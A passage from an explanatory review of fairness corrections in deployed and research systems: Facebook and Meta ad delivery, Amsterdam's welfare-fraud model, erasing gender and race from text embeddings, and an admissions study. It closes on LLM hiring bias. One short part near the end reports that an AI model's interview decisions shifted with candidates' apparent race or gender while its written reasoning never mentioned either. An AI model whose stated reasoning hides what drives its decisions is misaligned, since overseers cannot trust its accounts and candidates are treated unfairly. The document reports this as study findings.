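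Changing decisions after training can also make gaps between groups worse. Narla tested one such method, which sets thresholds by group, in areas including criminal justice, lending and education. It narrowed the gap in approval rates in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap had been larger than 20 percentage points, but widened it in three of the four cases where the gap had been under 5 points. The other five large-gap cases also improved when Narla either required a minimum group size or set the thresholds on separate data. The study did not test feature repair, but quantile repair has the same problem with small groups because it also makes a separate estimate for each group.

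Most of this evidence comes from a few public data sets, including the frequently used Adult and COMPAS. Chen and colleagues also wanted to test deployed systems, but found that organisations rarely release the code or data for those that make important decisions about people.

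## Two live systems that were corrected and then audited: Facebook advertising and Amsterdam welfare checks

Few organisations let outsiders check whether a fairness correction worked on real people. Researchers could check Facebook's by buying ads, and journalists could check the Amsterdam welfare office's because the city gave them its models and documents. Facebook deleted features and later adjusted the bids in its ad auctions, while Amsterdam changed how much each past case counted in training. Both remedies are simpler than quantile repair, which neither organisation used. The audits are still relevant to it because Facebook's problem came from proxies and Amsterdam's correction, like a quantile repair, relied on data about earlier cases.

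Amsterdam took part in research on a method closer to proxy repair. Statistics Netherlands' *Study on fair algorithms for policy-making* describes a technique, developed by a researcher named Helwegen, that uses estimated causal relations. It works on the principle that a model's outcome should stay the same if a person's sensitive characteristic changes, such as from a non-Western to a Western background. *Improving Fair Predictions Using Variational Inference In Causal Models* (2020) came out of a collaboration between the city and Statistics Netherlands on real data. The system the city later tried on live welfare applications used reweighting instead.

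### Facebook deletes the sensitive fields

Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool lets an advertiser upload a list of people, such as its customers, and advertise to similar users. The tool selects between 1% and 10% of a country's users, choosing those who share "common qualities" with the people on the list, called the source audience. A landlord who uploads a list of tenants who are nearly all White could end up advertising mainly to White people without choosing anyone by race.

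In March 2018, the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups sued Facebook under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in US housing. They settled a year later, and Facebook built a second version of the tool, Special Ad Audiences, for housing, job and credit ads. This version ignores users' age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school, ZIP code and the "interested in" field of their profiles. Facebook removed some likely proxies as well as protected attributes. But the settlement allowed the new version to use profession and field of study, which are linked to sex. It also compares people's online behaviour.

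The matching algorithm uses the people on the source list as its positive examples. If they are all women, anything more common among women helps predict who is on the list, even if the data has no gender column.

In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) tested the change with pairs of audiences. They drew lists of 10,000 people from public voter records in New York and North Carolina, which give each voter's age and gender and, in North Carolina, race. From each list they made a Lookalike audience and a Special Ad audience, each covering 1% of US users, and advertised Google's search engine to both. They could use the same ad with both tools because Facebook did not check whether an ad labelled as a housing, job or credit ad was one.

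The pairs were necessary because a second algorithm selects which members of an audience see an ad, and it adds its own skew. When the source list was half male, for example, about 70% of the people who saw the ad through the Lookalike audience were men. Both ads in a pair go through that second algorithm, so a difference between them mostly reflects the deleted fields.

| Source list | Lookalike audience | Special Ad audience |
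|---|---|---|
| All women | 96.1% women | 91.2% women |
| All men | Over 99% men | Over 95% men |

For the all-female list, deleting the fields raised the share of men from about 4% to 9%. The results for age were similar. A list of people aged 18–24 produced an average age of about 22 with either tool, and a list of people aged 65 or over produced averages between 57 and 63.

Facebook does not report the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers inferred it from audience sizes. They first asked Facebook how many people on a list of 900,000 White voters it could reach in a day. They then asked for the reach of an audience with and without the people on that list. If Facebook could reach 81,000 of the listed voters, and leaving them out shrank the audience by 37,000, the audience contained about 46% of the listed voters Facebook could reach. The researchers did the same with a list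 of 900,000 Black voters.

| Source list and tool | Share of the Black voters included | Share of the White voters included |
|---|---|---|
| Black voters, Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters, Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters, Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters, Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

In this test, deleting the fields did not reduce the racial skew. Black voters were 3.8 times as likely as White voters to be in the Lookalike audience built from Black voters, and 5.1 times as likely to be in the Special Ad audience. In a repeat with 20 separate lists for each race, the skew was slightly smaller with Special Ad audiences than with Lookalike audiences. The researchers call the results on race suggestive rather than conclusive because the figures cover only voters in North Carolina and most members of the audiences were not on either list.

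A separate study, Zang's *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity*, reached the same conclusion about race. In tests in January 2020 and January 2021, both tools favoured whichever race was dominant in the source list. The skew was larger when the people on the list had racially stereotypical names or lived in racially stereotypical ZIP codes. Special Ad Audiences does not use ZIP codes, so it presumably got the same information from other data.

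Sapiezynski and colleagues also tested the tool as an employer might use it, by looking for people similar to Facebook's own staff. They generated every possible company email address with two to five letters before the @ sign, more than 12 million in all, and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to users. When they aimed a job ad at the resulting Special Ad audience, 88% of the people who saw it were men, compared with 54% for an audience based on random phone numbers. Men aged 25–34 made up 48% of viewers, compared with 15% for the random audience.

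Sapiezynski and colleagues see the result as a normal consequence of removing a few fields from a system with a great deal of other data, which is redundant encoding on a large scale. They do not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement or building the tool incorrectly. Their study was directly relevant to policy because the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed a legal defence based on a similar approach in August 2019. A company accused of disparate impact could have defended its model by showing, among other things, that none of the important inputs was a close proxy for a protected group. A model that combines thousands of weak proxies might pass that test, because each input would be checked separately.

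### Meta adjusts who sees the ad

The 2019 settlement changed how Facebook built an audience but not how it chose who in that audience would see an ad. Sapiezynski and colleagues ran three job ads aimed at the same audience, which they expected to be roughly balanced by gender and age. Women made up 72% of the people who were shown the ad for supermarket jobs, while men made up 66% of those shown the ad for jobs in artificial intelligence.

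The US Department of Justice later sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, over such skews in the delivery of housing ads. In the settlement of 2022, Meta agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which compares the people who see an ad with the people who were eligible to see it. The measure of the difference, which Meta calls variance, is

variance = ½ × sum over groups *g* of |eligible share of *g* − delivered share of *g*|.

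This is the total variation distance between the two sets of shares. If an eligible audience is half male and 40% of the ad's impressions go to men, the variance is 0.1, which means that 10% of the impressions would have to move from women to men. (An impression is one showing of an ad to one person.)

The eligible share is also calculated from impressions rather than people, using all the ads that members of the audience saw in the previous 30 days. In an audience of 100 men and 100 women, if each man saw 30 ads and each woman saw 20, the eligible share of men is 60%. A perfectly compliant ad would go to men 60% of the time.

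*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) explains Meta's design. Meta holds an auction each time it has space to show someone an ad, and a controller can multiply a housing ad's bid to make it more likely to win. Whether it does so depends on a numerical summary of the person and on whether each group has so far received too many or too few of the ad's impressions. In training, the controller gains a point for each new impression that goes to an under-served group and loses one for each that goes to an over-served group, so it learns which kinds of people to bid more for.

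The controller never receives an individual's gender or race. Meta knows most users' gender from their profiles and estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes, but it uses this information only to calculate totals for each ad, and it adds random noise to those totals for privacy. The summary of the person has to stand in for gender and race, so the system deliberately uses proxies to undo a skew that other proxies helped to cause. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that the effect, if the system succeeds, is the same as using gender and race directly. Lipton and colleagues made the same objection to methods that hide S from the finished model.

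This correction has a numerical target, unlike the deletion of fields. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, variance must be at most 10% for gender in 91.7% of ads and for race in 81%. The consulting firm Guidehouse checks compliance, but Meta pays it and supplies the data.

### An outside test of Meta's system

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system by running the same ads with and without it. They switched it on by declaring an ad to be about housing. They used six ads unrelated to housing, because Meta might reject an undeclared housing ad. One was for a hair product that they expected Meta to show mainly to Black women, another was for golf, and the other four promoted two universities, insurance and a financial product.

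Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records and contained equal numbers of Black and White men and women. The researchers tested each ad on three audiences, once for race and once for gender, which gave 36 pairs.

In all 18 pairs where variance by race was measured, it was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. In 15 of those pairs, it was below 5% with the system. Variance by gender had less room to improve, since it was already below 5% without the system in 15 of the 18 pairs.

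These figures make the system look somewhat better than it was. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them as the average result of the ads that ran with the system on. This assumes that the system was on target on average, so a consistent error would not show up. But ads with very different natural audiences all reached a similar racial mix with the system on, which is good evidence that it had a substantial effect. For the hair product, the share of impressions going to Black users fell from 60–65% to 43–44%.

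The correction reduced an ad's reach by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. A likely reason is that the system bids more for people the ad would otherwise have missed, so a fixed budget buys fewer impressions. In four of the six pairs for the hair product, the ad reached fewer people in both groups. This is levelling down, as in the medical models that close a gap by getting worse for everyone, and a more equal audience for a housing ad doesn't help Black women looking for a home if fewer of them see it.

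Imana and colleagues also found weaknesses in the settlement's target:

- It counts impressions, so showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced if the eligible audience were half male.
- It counts every ad equally, however many people see it. Meta could meet the race target while leaving out the largest 19% of ads. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, the largest 19% received 79% of all impressions.

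The second point describes something the settlement allows, and the researchers do not claim that Meta does it.

Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where the legal targets do not apply. When the researchers declared the hair product ad to be a job or credit ad, 55–60% of its impressions went to Black users, much closer to the share without correction than to the share for housing. They tested only one ad this way, on three audiences, so the difference may not hold for other ads.

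A much simpler method reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, and cost less per person. The researchers divided the $20 equally among four campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, and advertisers seldom know users' race, so Meta would have to estimate it to offer them this method. The method also treats people openly according to race and sex, which Meta's system avoids doing for individuals. The result agrees with Lipton and colleagues' theorem that open adjustment by group is at least as accurate as a blind rule, although the gain here was in cost and reach.

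### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. By the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted fewer investigations, and wanted a higher share of them to uncover a real problem.

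The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. Gender, nationality and age were not among them, and the designers also tried to leave out proxies such as postcodes. The model was an explainable boosting machine, a type that shows how much each feature contributed to a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

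Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains how the newsroom audited the system. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists wrote tests for the city to run and received the totals. They had to trust these totals, but they largely matched the city's internal reports.

The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Investigators had judged more than half of these cases "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The model therefore learned from people who had already attracted suspicion. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

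The city measured fairness by the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. For the original model, Lighthouse Reports gives that share and three other rates:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
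| Wrongly flagged, among those who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The last row favours the non-Dutch group, because flags on its members were more likely to be right. The criteria conflict because the two groups have different rates of problem cases. The percentages imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data deserved investigation. Both rates are far above the 7% that caseworkers flagged, which suggests that the figures come from past investigations or that reviewers applied a much broader standard.

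The city's measure can also hide unequal treatment of people who have done nothing wrong. In the non-Dutch group, 40% of applicants did not need investigating, compared with 53% in the Dutch group. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, the chance of a wrong flag among those who did not need investigating would have been 35% for the non-Dutch and 26% for the Dutch.

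Lighthouse Reports' methodology gives these results as rounded percentages without counts. The smallest groups that fit the percentages in all four rows are 1,599 Dutch and 345 non-Dutch applicants. With groups of that size, the 95% confidence interval for the 4-point gap in the city's measure would run from about −0.4 to 8.3 points, so chance alone could have produced the gap. The 18-point gap among people who did not need investigating is much clearer, with an interval from about 9 to 27 points. Larger groups would narrow both intervals.

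The city also tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. By its measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

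### Changing how much each record counts

The city responded with reweighting, also called reweighing, which leaves every feature and label unchanged but makes some training records count more than others. In the standard version, a record from group *s* with label *y* gets the weight

weight = P(*s*) × P(*y*) / P(*s*, *y*).

The numerator is the share of cases that would have a given combination of group and label if the two were independent, and the denominator is the share that actually has it. Suppose 600 of 1,000 past cases concern people with a Western nationality and 400 concern people with a non-Western one. Suppose also that investigators found problems in 240 cases from each group, which is 40% of the Western cases and 60% of the non-Western cases.

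| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, problem | 240 | 1.20 | 288 |
| Western, no problem | 360 | 0.87 | 312 |
| Non-Western, problem | 240 | 0.80 | 192 |
| Non-Western, no problem | 160 | 1.30 | 208 |

After weighting, 48% of the cases in each group have a problem, so nationality no longer predicts the label. Amsterdam changed the weights in the same directions. Among applicants worth investigating, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the remaining applicants, it did the reverse.

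Unlike quantile repair, reweighting needs group labels only for training, so the finished model can run without an applicant's nationality. It guarantees less than a full joint repair because it only makes the label independent of S in the training data. The features still predict nationality, and a model that uses them can still flag the groups at different rates.

In Amsterdam's tests, the correction made the shares of Western and non-Western applicants who were wrongly flagged almost equal, as intended. But men were as likely as before to face a needless investigation, because the city had corrected only for nationality. The gap between parents and other applicants grew, and so did the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in how often a flag was wrong. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, warned that equal results by nationality could hide unfair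 treatment of smaller groups, such as women with a migration background.

The new model also appeared to be better than caseworkers at finding problem applications, with 20% higher accuracy in internal tests. The city decided to use it on live applications.

### The pilot and its reversed results

The model scored nearly 1,600 applications during the 2023 pilot. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system in the Algorithm Register, dates the pilot from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August.

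Most of the gaps between groups had now reversed. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than non-Dutch applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations than the old process, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right.

Chance could explain some of this reversal. Neither Lighthouse Reports nor the Pulitzer Center says how many of the 1,600 applicants were women or how many of those women the model wrongly flagged. The uncertainty in the 22% figure can still be estimated by assuming that half were women, but it also depends on how common wrong flags were.

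| Men wrongly flagged | Women wrongly flagged | 95% confidence interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.1% | 0.81 to 1.83 |
| 10% | 12.2% | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| 20% | 24.4% | 1.01 to 1.47 |

A ratio of 1 means equal treatment. The pilot was too small to show that the model treated women worse than men, unless the model wrongly flagged about a fifth or more of all applicants. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants is harder to judge without the size of each group, and if the non-Dutch group was small, its rate was especially uncertain. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the system was not discriminating. He and others wanted about 12 more months of testing, which would have given a more reliable answer.

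If the reversal was real, one possible cause is that the applicants in the training data differed from those the model later scored. The weights were based on people caseworkers had already chosen to investigate. Caseworkers may have investigated only the most suspicious non-Dutch applicants but a wider range of Dutch ones. Nationality would then predict problems among the investigated cases even if it did not among applicants in general. Weights that cancelled this link would overcorrect for ordinary applicants, and the model would flag too many Dutch people. A quantile repair that took its distributions from the same cases could go wrong in a similar way.

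This explanation doesn't fully account for the pilot results, because the city had already tested the system on ordinary applications from 2021 and 2022, and its correction seemed to work before the pilot. Unless the difference was due to chance, something must also have changed between that test and the pilot, such as the applicants or the way staff judged them. Lighthouse Reports compares the corrected model's pilot results with the original model's earlier results, so both the model and the applicants differ.

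The threshold probably explains the increase in investigations. Suppose half of the training cases and 7% of ordinary applications deserve investigation, and the two sets do not otherwise differ. If the model's scores are accurate for the training data, an ordinary applicant with a score of 0.56 has only about a 9% chance of deserving investigation. Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was too low and said the city could easily have raised it. A different threshold might also have changed the gaps between groups, but nothing published shows it would have removed the reversal.

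Poor labels could have affected both the model and the audit, because staff decided which past cases were worth investigating and which of the model's flags were wrong. If they judged women more leniently after an investigation, a correct flag would more often count as wrong for a woman than for a man. The statistics would then show a bias against women that the model did not have. Checking this would require independent reviewers to judge the same cases without knowing the applicant's gender or nationality.

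The threshold is the best-supported explanation for the model's poor performance. There is much weaker evidence for what reversed the gaps, and chance could plausibly explain the gap between women and men.

### How the project ended

The sources also disagree about when the project ended. The best-supported date is late November 2023, when Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." The Algorithm Register gives September 2023 as the end date, which is probably when the system went out of use. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that the city shelved the project in the fall of 2024, nearly a year after the journalists began reporting. The year 2024 is probably a mistake, because the journalists requested the city's documents in January 2023, and nearly a year after that would be late 2023.

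The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. It had also consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included welfare recipients. The committee's objections led the city to use fewer features and leave out age, but in March 2022 the committee called for an end to the experiment. It argued that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

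The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the system as out of use but still lists the advantages the city expected before the pilot, including more equal treatment of groups and better judgement than staff. Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate, although the city's test had found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

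## Erasing gender and race from text representations, 2018–2026

Amsterdam's model had 15 named features, so its designers could look at each one and drop those that seemed to stand in for nationality. Software that screens CVs often turns the text into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. None of these numbers has a clear meaning on its own, so designers can't inspect or repair them one by one.

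Models trained on large amounts of text can represent a word or document as a list of numbers, called an embedding. They give similar embeddings to words or documents used in similar ways. Each embedding is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and "nurse" lies closer to "caregiver" than to "gravel". A direction in this space corresponds to a weighted sum of the numbers. Some directions roughly track a property such as gender, and a well-known example is the difference between the embeddings of "he" and "she".

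Text is full of proxies. Besides names and pronouns, a club, a college or a choice of words can reveal a person's sex. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, Reuters, 2018) reported that an Amazon team had been building a tool since 2014 that gave job applicants one to five stars. By 2015, the company had realised that the tool's ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The tool was trained on ten years of CVs, most of them from men (*Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women*, Recruiter, 2018). It marked down CVs that contained the word "women's" and candidates from certain women's colleges (Goodman, *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*). The version of the Reuters story in Arab News (2018) adds that the results were almost random by the time Amazon shut the project down.

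### Attributes that survived removal

Adversarial removal trains an encoder to produce representations from which S is hard to predict for a second network, the adversary. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested this method on tweets. The encoders learned either to tell positive tweets from negative ones or to detect tweets that mentioned another user. The data were balanced, so guessing S would be right 50% of the time. After training, Elazar and Goldberg discarded the adversary and trained a new network of the same design, the attacker, to predict S from the encoder's representations.

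| Task and attribute | Attacker's accuracy, no removal | Attacker's accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary's own accuracy was around 50% in every case, so a developer who trusted it would have concluded that S was gone. On tweets the encoder had never seen, the attacker predicted race from the sentiment representations even more accurately (59.7%). Elazar and Goldberg tried making the adversary larger, giving it more weight and using several adversaries at once. Five adversaries together lowered the attacker's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn its main task.

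The tweets whose writers' race remained easy to predict contained rarer words. Such words appear too rarely in training for the encoder to learn to remove them. The race results are an extreme case, because the race labels were inferred partly from the words in the tweets.

An older remedy changed the embeddings of single words. It took the direction from "she" to "he" and set every neutral word's position along it to zero, so that "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he". In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 500 words that had leaned most towards each gender before this treatment and used a standard clustering algorithm to sort all 1,000 treated words into two groups. The groups matched the words' original leanings 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before treatment. In a second test, a classifier trained on 1,000 treated words predicted the original leaning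 of 4,000 others with 89% accuracy.

Removing the "he–she" direction from word embeddings barely changes the distances between neutral words. "Nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and "teacher", which also leaned towards "she" before the removal. Gonen and Goldberg warned that a CV classifier could therefore still learn to favour men from stereotypical words, even if its inputs contained nothing along that direction.

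### Linear erasure by repeated projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, replaced the hand-picked direction with directions learned from data. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, repeats two steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict S from the embeddings. Its weights *w* define a direction.
2. Remove each embedding's component along that direction: x′ = x − [(w · x) / (w · w)] w.

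Suppose the classifier's score for gender is twice the first number plus the second, so *w* is (2, 1). An embedding of (3, 1) scores 7, and the formula changes it to (0.2, −0.4), which scores 0. Every embedding now scores 0, so this classifier can no longer predict gender. Another classifier may still predict it from the other dimensions, so the procedure repeats until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

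On word embeddings, 35 rounds of erasure reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network trained on the resulting embeddings still predicted gender with 85% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues expected this and warned that the method does not protect an attribute from non-linear classifiers.

They also tested the method on predicting people's professions from 393,423 online biographies. They measured fairness by the gap between men's and women's true positive rates, taking the root mean square over 28 professions. With embeddings from BERT, an early language model, erasure cut this gap from 0.184 to 0.095 and lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2%.

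Removing gender iteratively took 300 classifiers in one case, each of which removed one dimension. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that a single projection along the difference between the two groups' averages hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method. It also disturbed the other relations between words less.

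### LEACE and the condition of equal averages

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explained why one projection can be enough. They proved that every group has the same average embedding if and only if no linear predictor of S can beat a constant guess on any convex loss, the kind of error measure that ordinary training minimises.

One half of the proof shows that no linear predictor beats a constant if the groups have equal average embeddings. A linear predictor's average output for a group depends only on the group's average embedding, so the groups' average outputs are also equal. With a convex loss, replacing each person's output with their group's average output never increases the total loss. That replacement gives everyone the same output, so a constant does at least as well as the predictor.

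Many transformations make the averages equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the embeddings least, as measured by average squared distance. It rescales the embeddings so that their numbers are uncorrelated and equally spread out, removes the direction that separates the group averages, and then undoes the rescaling. For two groups, the result is

r(x) = x − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ],

where δ is the difference between the group averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together. The fraction is a score calculated from the embedding alone, and its average is exactly 1 higher in one group than in the other. Subtracting δ times this score therefore closes the gap. Linear residualisation closes the same gap using each person's recorded group, but LEACE needs group labels only to calculate δ, so a lender could apply it to new applicants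 without asking their sex.

The rescaling matters when the numbers are correlated. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and only the first has different averages for men and women. Setting the first to a constant would hide gender from linear models. LEACE instead replaces it with a value predicted from the second, which is closer to the original on average and so less likely to disrupt a model that already uses the embeddings.

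After LEACE, logistic regression could no longer predict gender from the BERT embeddings of the biographies. The profession gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when Belrose and colleagues retrained the profession classifier on the erased embeddings, the gap rose to 0.158. An employer who received only the erased data would have to retrain in the same way.

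### Why a gap remains within professions

Text representations can have the same average for all men and all women but different averages for male and female nurses. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that a useful representation cannot have both kinds of equality if the attribute, here gender, is associated with the task.

Suppose a set of biographies covers only nurses and surgeons, and that 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses. Suppose also that erasure has worked within each profession, so male and female nurses share an average embedding *n*, and male and female surgeons share an average *g*. The averages for all women and all men are then

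women: 0.8*n* + 0.2*g*, men: 0.2*n* + 0.8*g*.

These differ by 0.6(*n* − *g*), so they are equal only if *n* = *g*, in which case no linear model can tell nurses from surgeons. LEACE makes the overall averages equal, so it must either destroy the linear signal for profession or leave a difference between men and women within at least one profession. This probably explains part of the gap that remained in the biographies, although the proof covers only tasks with two outcomes.

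The 2026 paper's experiments used face photographs and chest X-rays instead of text. After LEACE, attributes remained detectable within task categories in all four image models tested on faces. The paper's variant of LEACE equalises averages within each category, and on the X-rays it recovered most of the accuracy that LEACE had lost. Ravfogel and colleagues had already tried something similar, training each classifier on the members of one randomly chosen profession. Another option is to match the groups' covariances as well as their averages. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) cites earlier work in which this significantly reduced the profession gap with embeddings from the language model Llama 2.

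### Training an admissions model on biased scores

Most of these experiments took the labels as correct. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, studied what happens when the labels are biased. They used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as the truth and created biased labels by raising men's scores by an average of *b* points and lowering women's by the same average. They varied *b* from 0 to 2.5, so the largest bias put men an average of five points ahead of women with the same original score.

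In one study, researchers embedded each applicant's CV, essays, letters and transcripts with an OpenAI model and trained a regression on the resulting numbers, about 1,000 per person. They left out gender as a feature, but a model could still predict it from the embeddings with an almost perfect AUC of 99.6%.

To measure bias, they used a language model to write a male and a female version of each application, changing names, pronouns, titles and memberships such as fraternities. The audit bias is the average predicted score of the male versions minus that of the female versions. They proved that, for labels biased in this way,

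audit bias = bias with correct labels + 2*b* × (change in the predicted chance of being male).

The last term, the average difference between the male and female versions, was 0.91. With correct labels, the model favoured women by 0.64 points. The formula gives a bias in favour of men of about 1.2 points at *b* = 1 and about 3.9 points at *b* = 2.5. If the programme admitted the top 20% by predicted score, almost no women would get in at the highest level of bias.

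The model favoured women by 0.64 points, although the officers' scores it had learned from showed no significant gender difference after Isley and colleagues accounted for the criteria that officers use (0.17 points in favour of men, 95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.41). The researchers suggest that the embeddings missed some relevant qualifications that were more common among women, so the model used signs of gender instead. They add that Amazon's tool could have marked down the word "women's" for a similar reason, even if past hiring decisions had been fair. The published facts about Amazon are not enough to tell whether this or unfair past hiring was the cause.

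### What three remedies did to admissions

Isley and colleagues compared three ways of removing gender. Orthogonalisation makes every number in the embedding uncorrelated with gender. Redaction hides names and replaces words such as "he" with "they" before computing the embedding. Marginalisation keeps the original model but gives each applicant a weighted average of the predictions for their male and female versions.

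| Method | AUC for predicting gender | Audit bias | Class admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full embeddings | 99.6% | Grows with *b* | Almost no women at *b* = 2.5 |
| Orthogonalisation | Not reported | Moderate | Lower scores than with the rubric |
| Redaction | 81.3% | Zero by design | Can still reproduce the label bias |
| Marginalisation | Not applicable | Zero by design | Far fewer women and lower scores than with the rubric |
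| Expert rubric | 61.7% | Close to zero | Most balanced, with the highest scores |

Orthogonalisation helps against this kind of label bias. An ordinary linear regression on residualised features gives them the same weights as if S were included, and omits the effect of S, which absorbs a bias that depends only on gender. But it also omits any true difference between the groups. If the women who apply are better qualified on average, the model has to cancel out that difference to give both groups the same average prediction. Isley and colleagues think equalising the averages in this way explains both the weaker class and the remaining audit bias. They also note that it might count as illegal gender balancing in the United States.

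Redacting gendered words guarantees a pass on an audit that changes only names and pronouns, because the male and female versions of an application become identical. But real men and women still write different applications, and a model could tell them apart with an AUC of 81.3%. A model trained on biased labels can use those differences to score women lower, and the audit would not detect it.

Marginalisation passes the audit for a similar reason. The original model favoured women, which partly made up for qualifications missing from the embeddings. Averaging the two versions removed that advantage, so the corrected model underrated women.

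### Keeping only what the experts look for

For their own method, Isley and colleagues worked with the admissions staff to list 396 measures that officers consider relevant, such as grades in particular courses, seniority at work and the strength of a recommendation. Of these, 335 came from transcripts. A language model then scored every application on each measure, and the prediction model used those scores in place of the embeddings. Gender was hard to predict from these scores (AUC 61.7%), and the audit bias stayed near zero however biased the labels were.

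This comparison somewhat favours the rubric because it treats the officers' scores as the truth. The rubric came from the officers' own scoring guide, and the researchers revised it when early predictions differed sharply from the officers' judgement, so it should predict those scores well. Another test partly addresses this problem by using first-year grades in quantitative courses as the truth, with the same kind of planted bias. The rubric again selected stronger students than the embeddings did, but the test could include only people who had been admitted and enrolled.

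The rubric protects much less well when the bias concerns a legitimate criterion. In another experiment, Isley and colleagues rewarded applicants who had studied business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric lists these subjects, so the model learned to overvalue them. Audit bias stayed near zero and more women got in than with the embeddings, but the quality of the class fell as the reward grew, eventually below that of the class chosen with embeddings.

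Writing a rubric also takes time and expertise, and an organisation can include a biased criterion, just as a lender can declare a profitable proxy admissible. The study covers one programme and uses only one family of language models to score the applications.

### Editing race and gender inside a language model

Employers can also ask a language model directly whether to interview someone, without training a model on past decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested this with real CVs from IT workers. They varied the names and pronouns on each CV to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate, and compared the interview rates. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

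In simple prompts, the instructions worked, and the racial gap was at most about 2 percentage points in the four open models. It grew when the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture. With text from Meta's careers page, Mistral Small 24B's gap rose to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Gaps reached 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and 15 points with some individual instructions. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, even after the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's text.

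Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt limited acceptance to the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and found no mention of either in its written reasoning.

Their remedy changes the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each piece of text:

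1. Run the model on short invented scenarios that signal different races or genders, and average the activations for each group at each layer.
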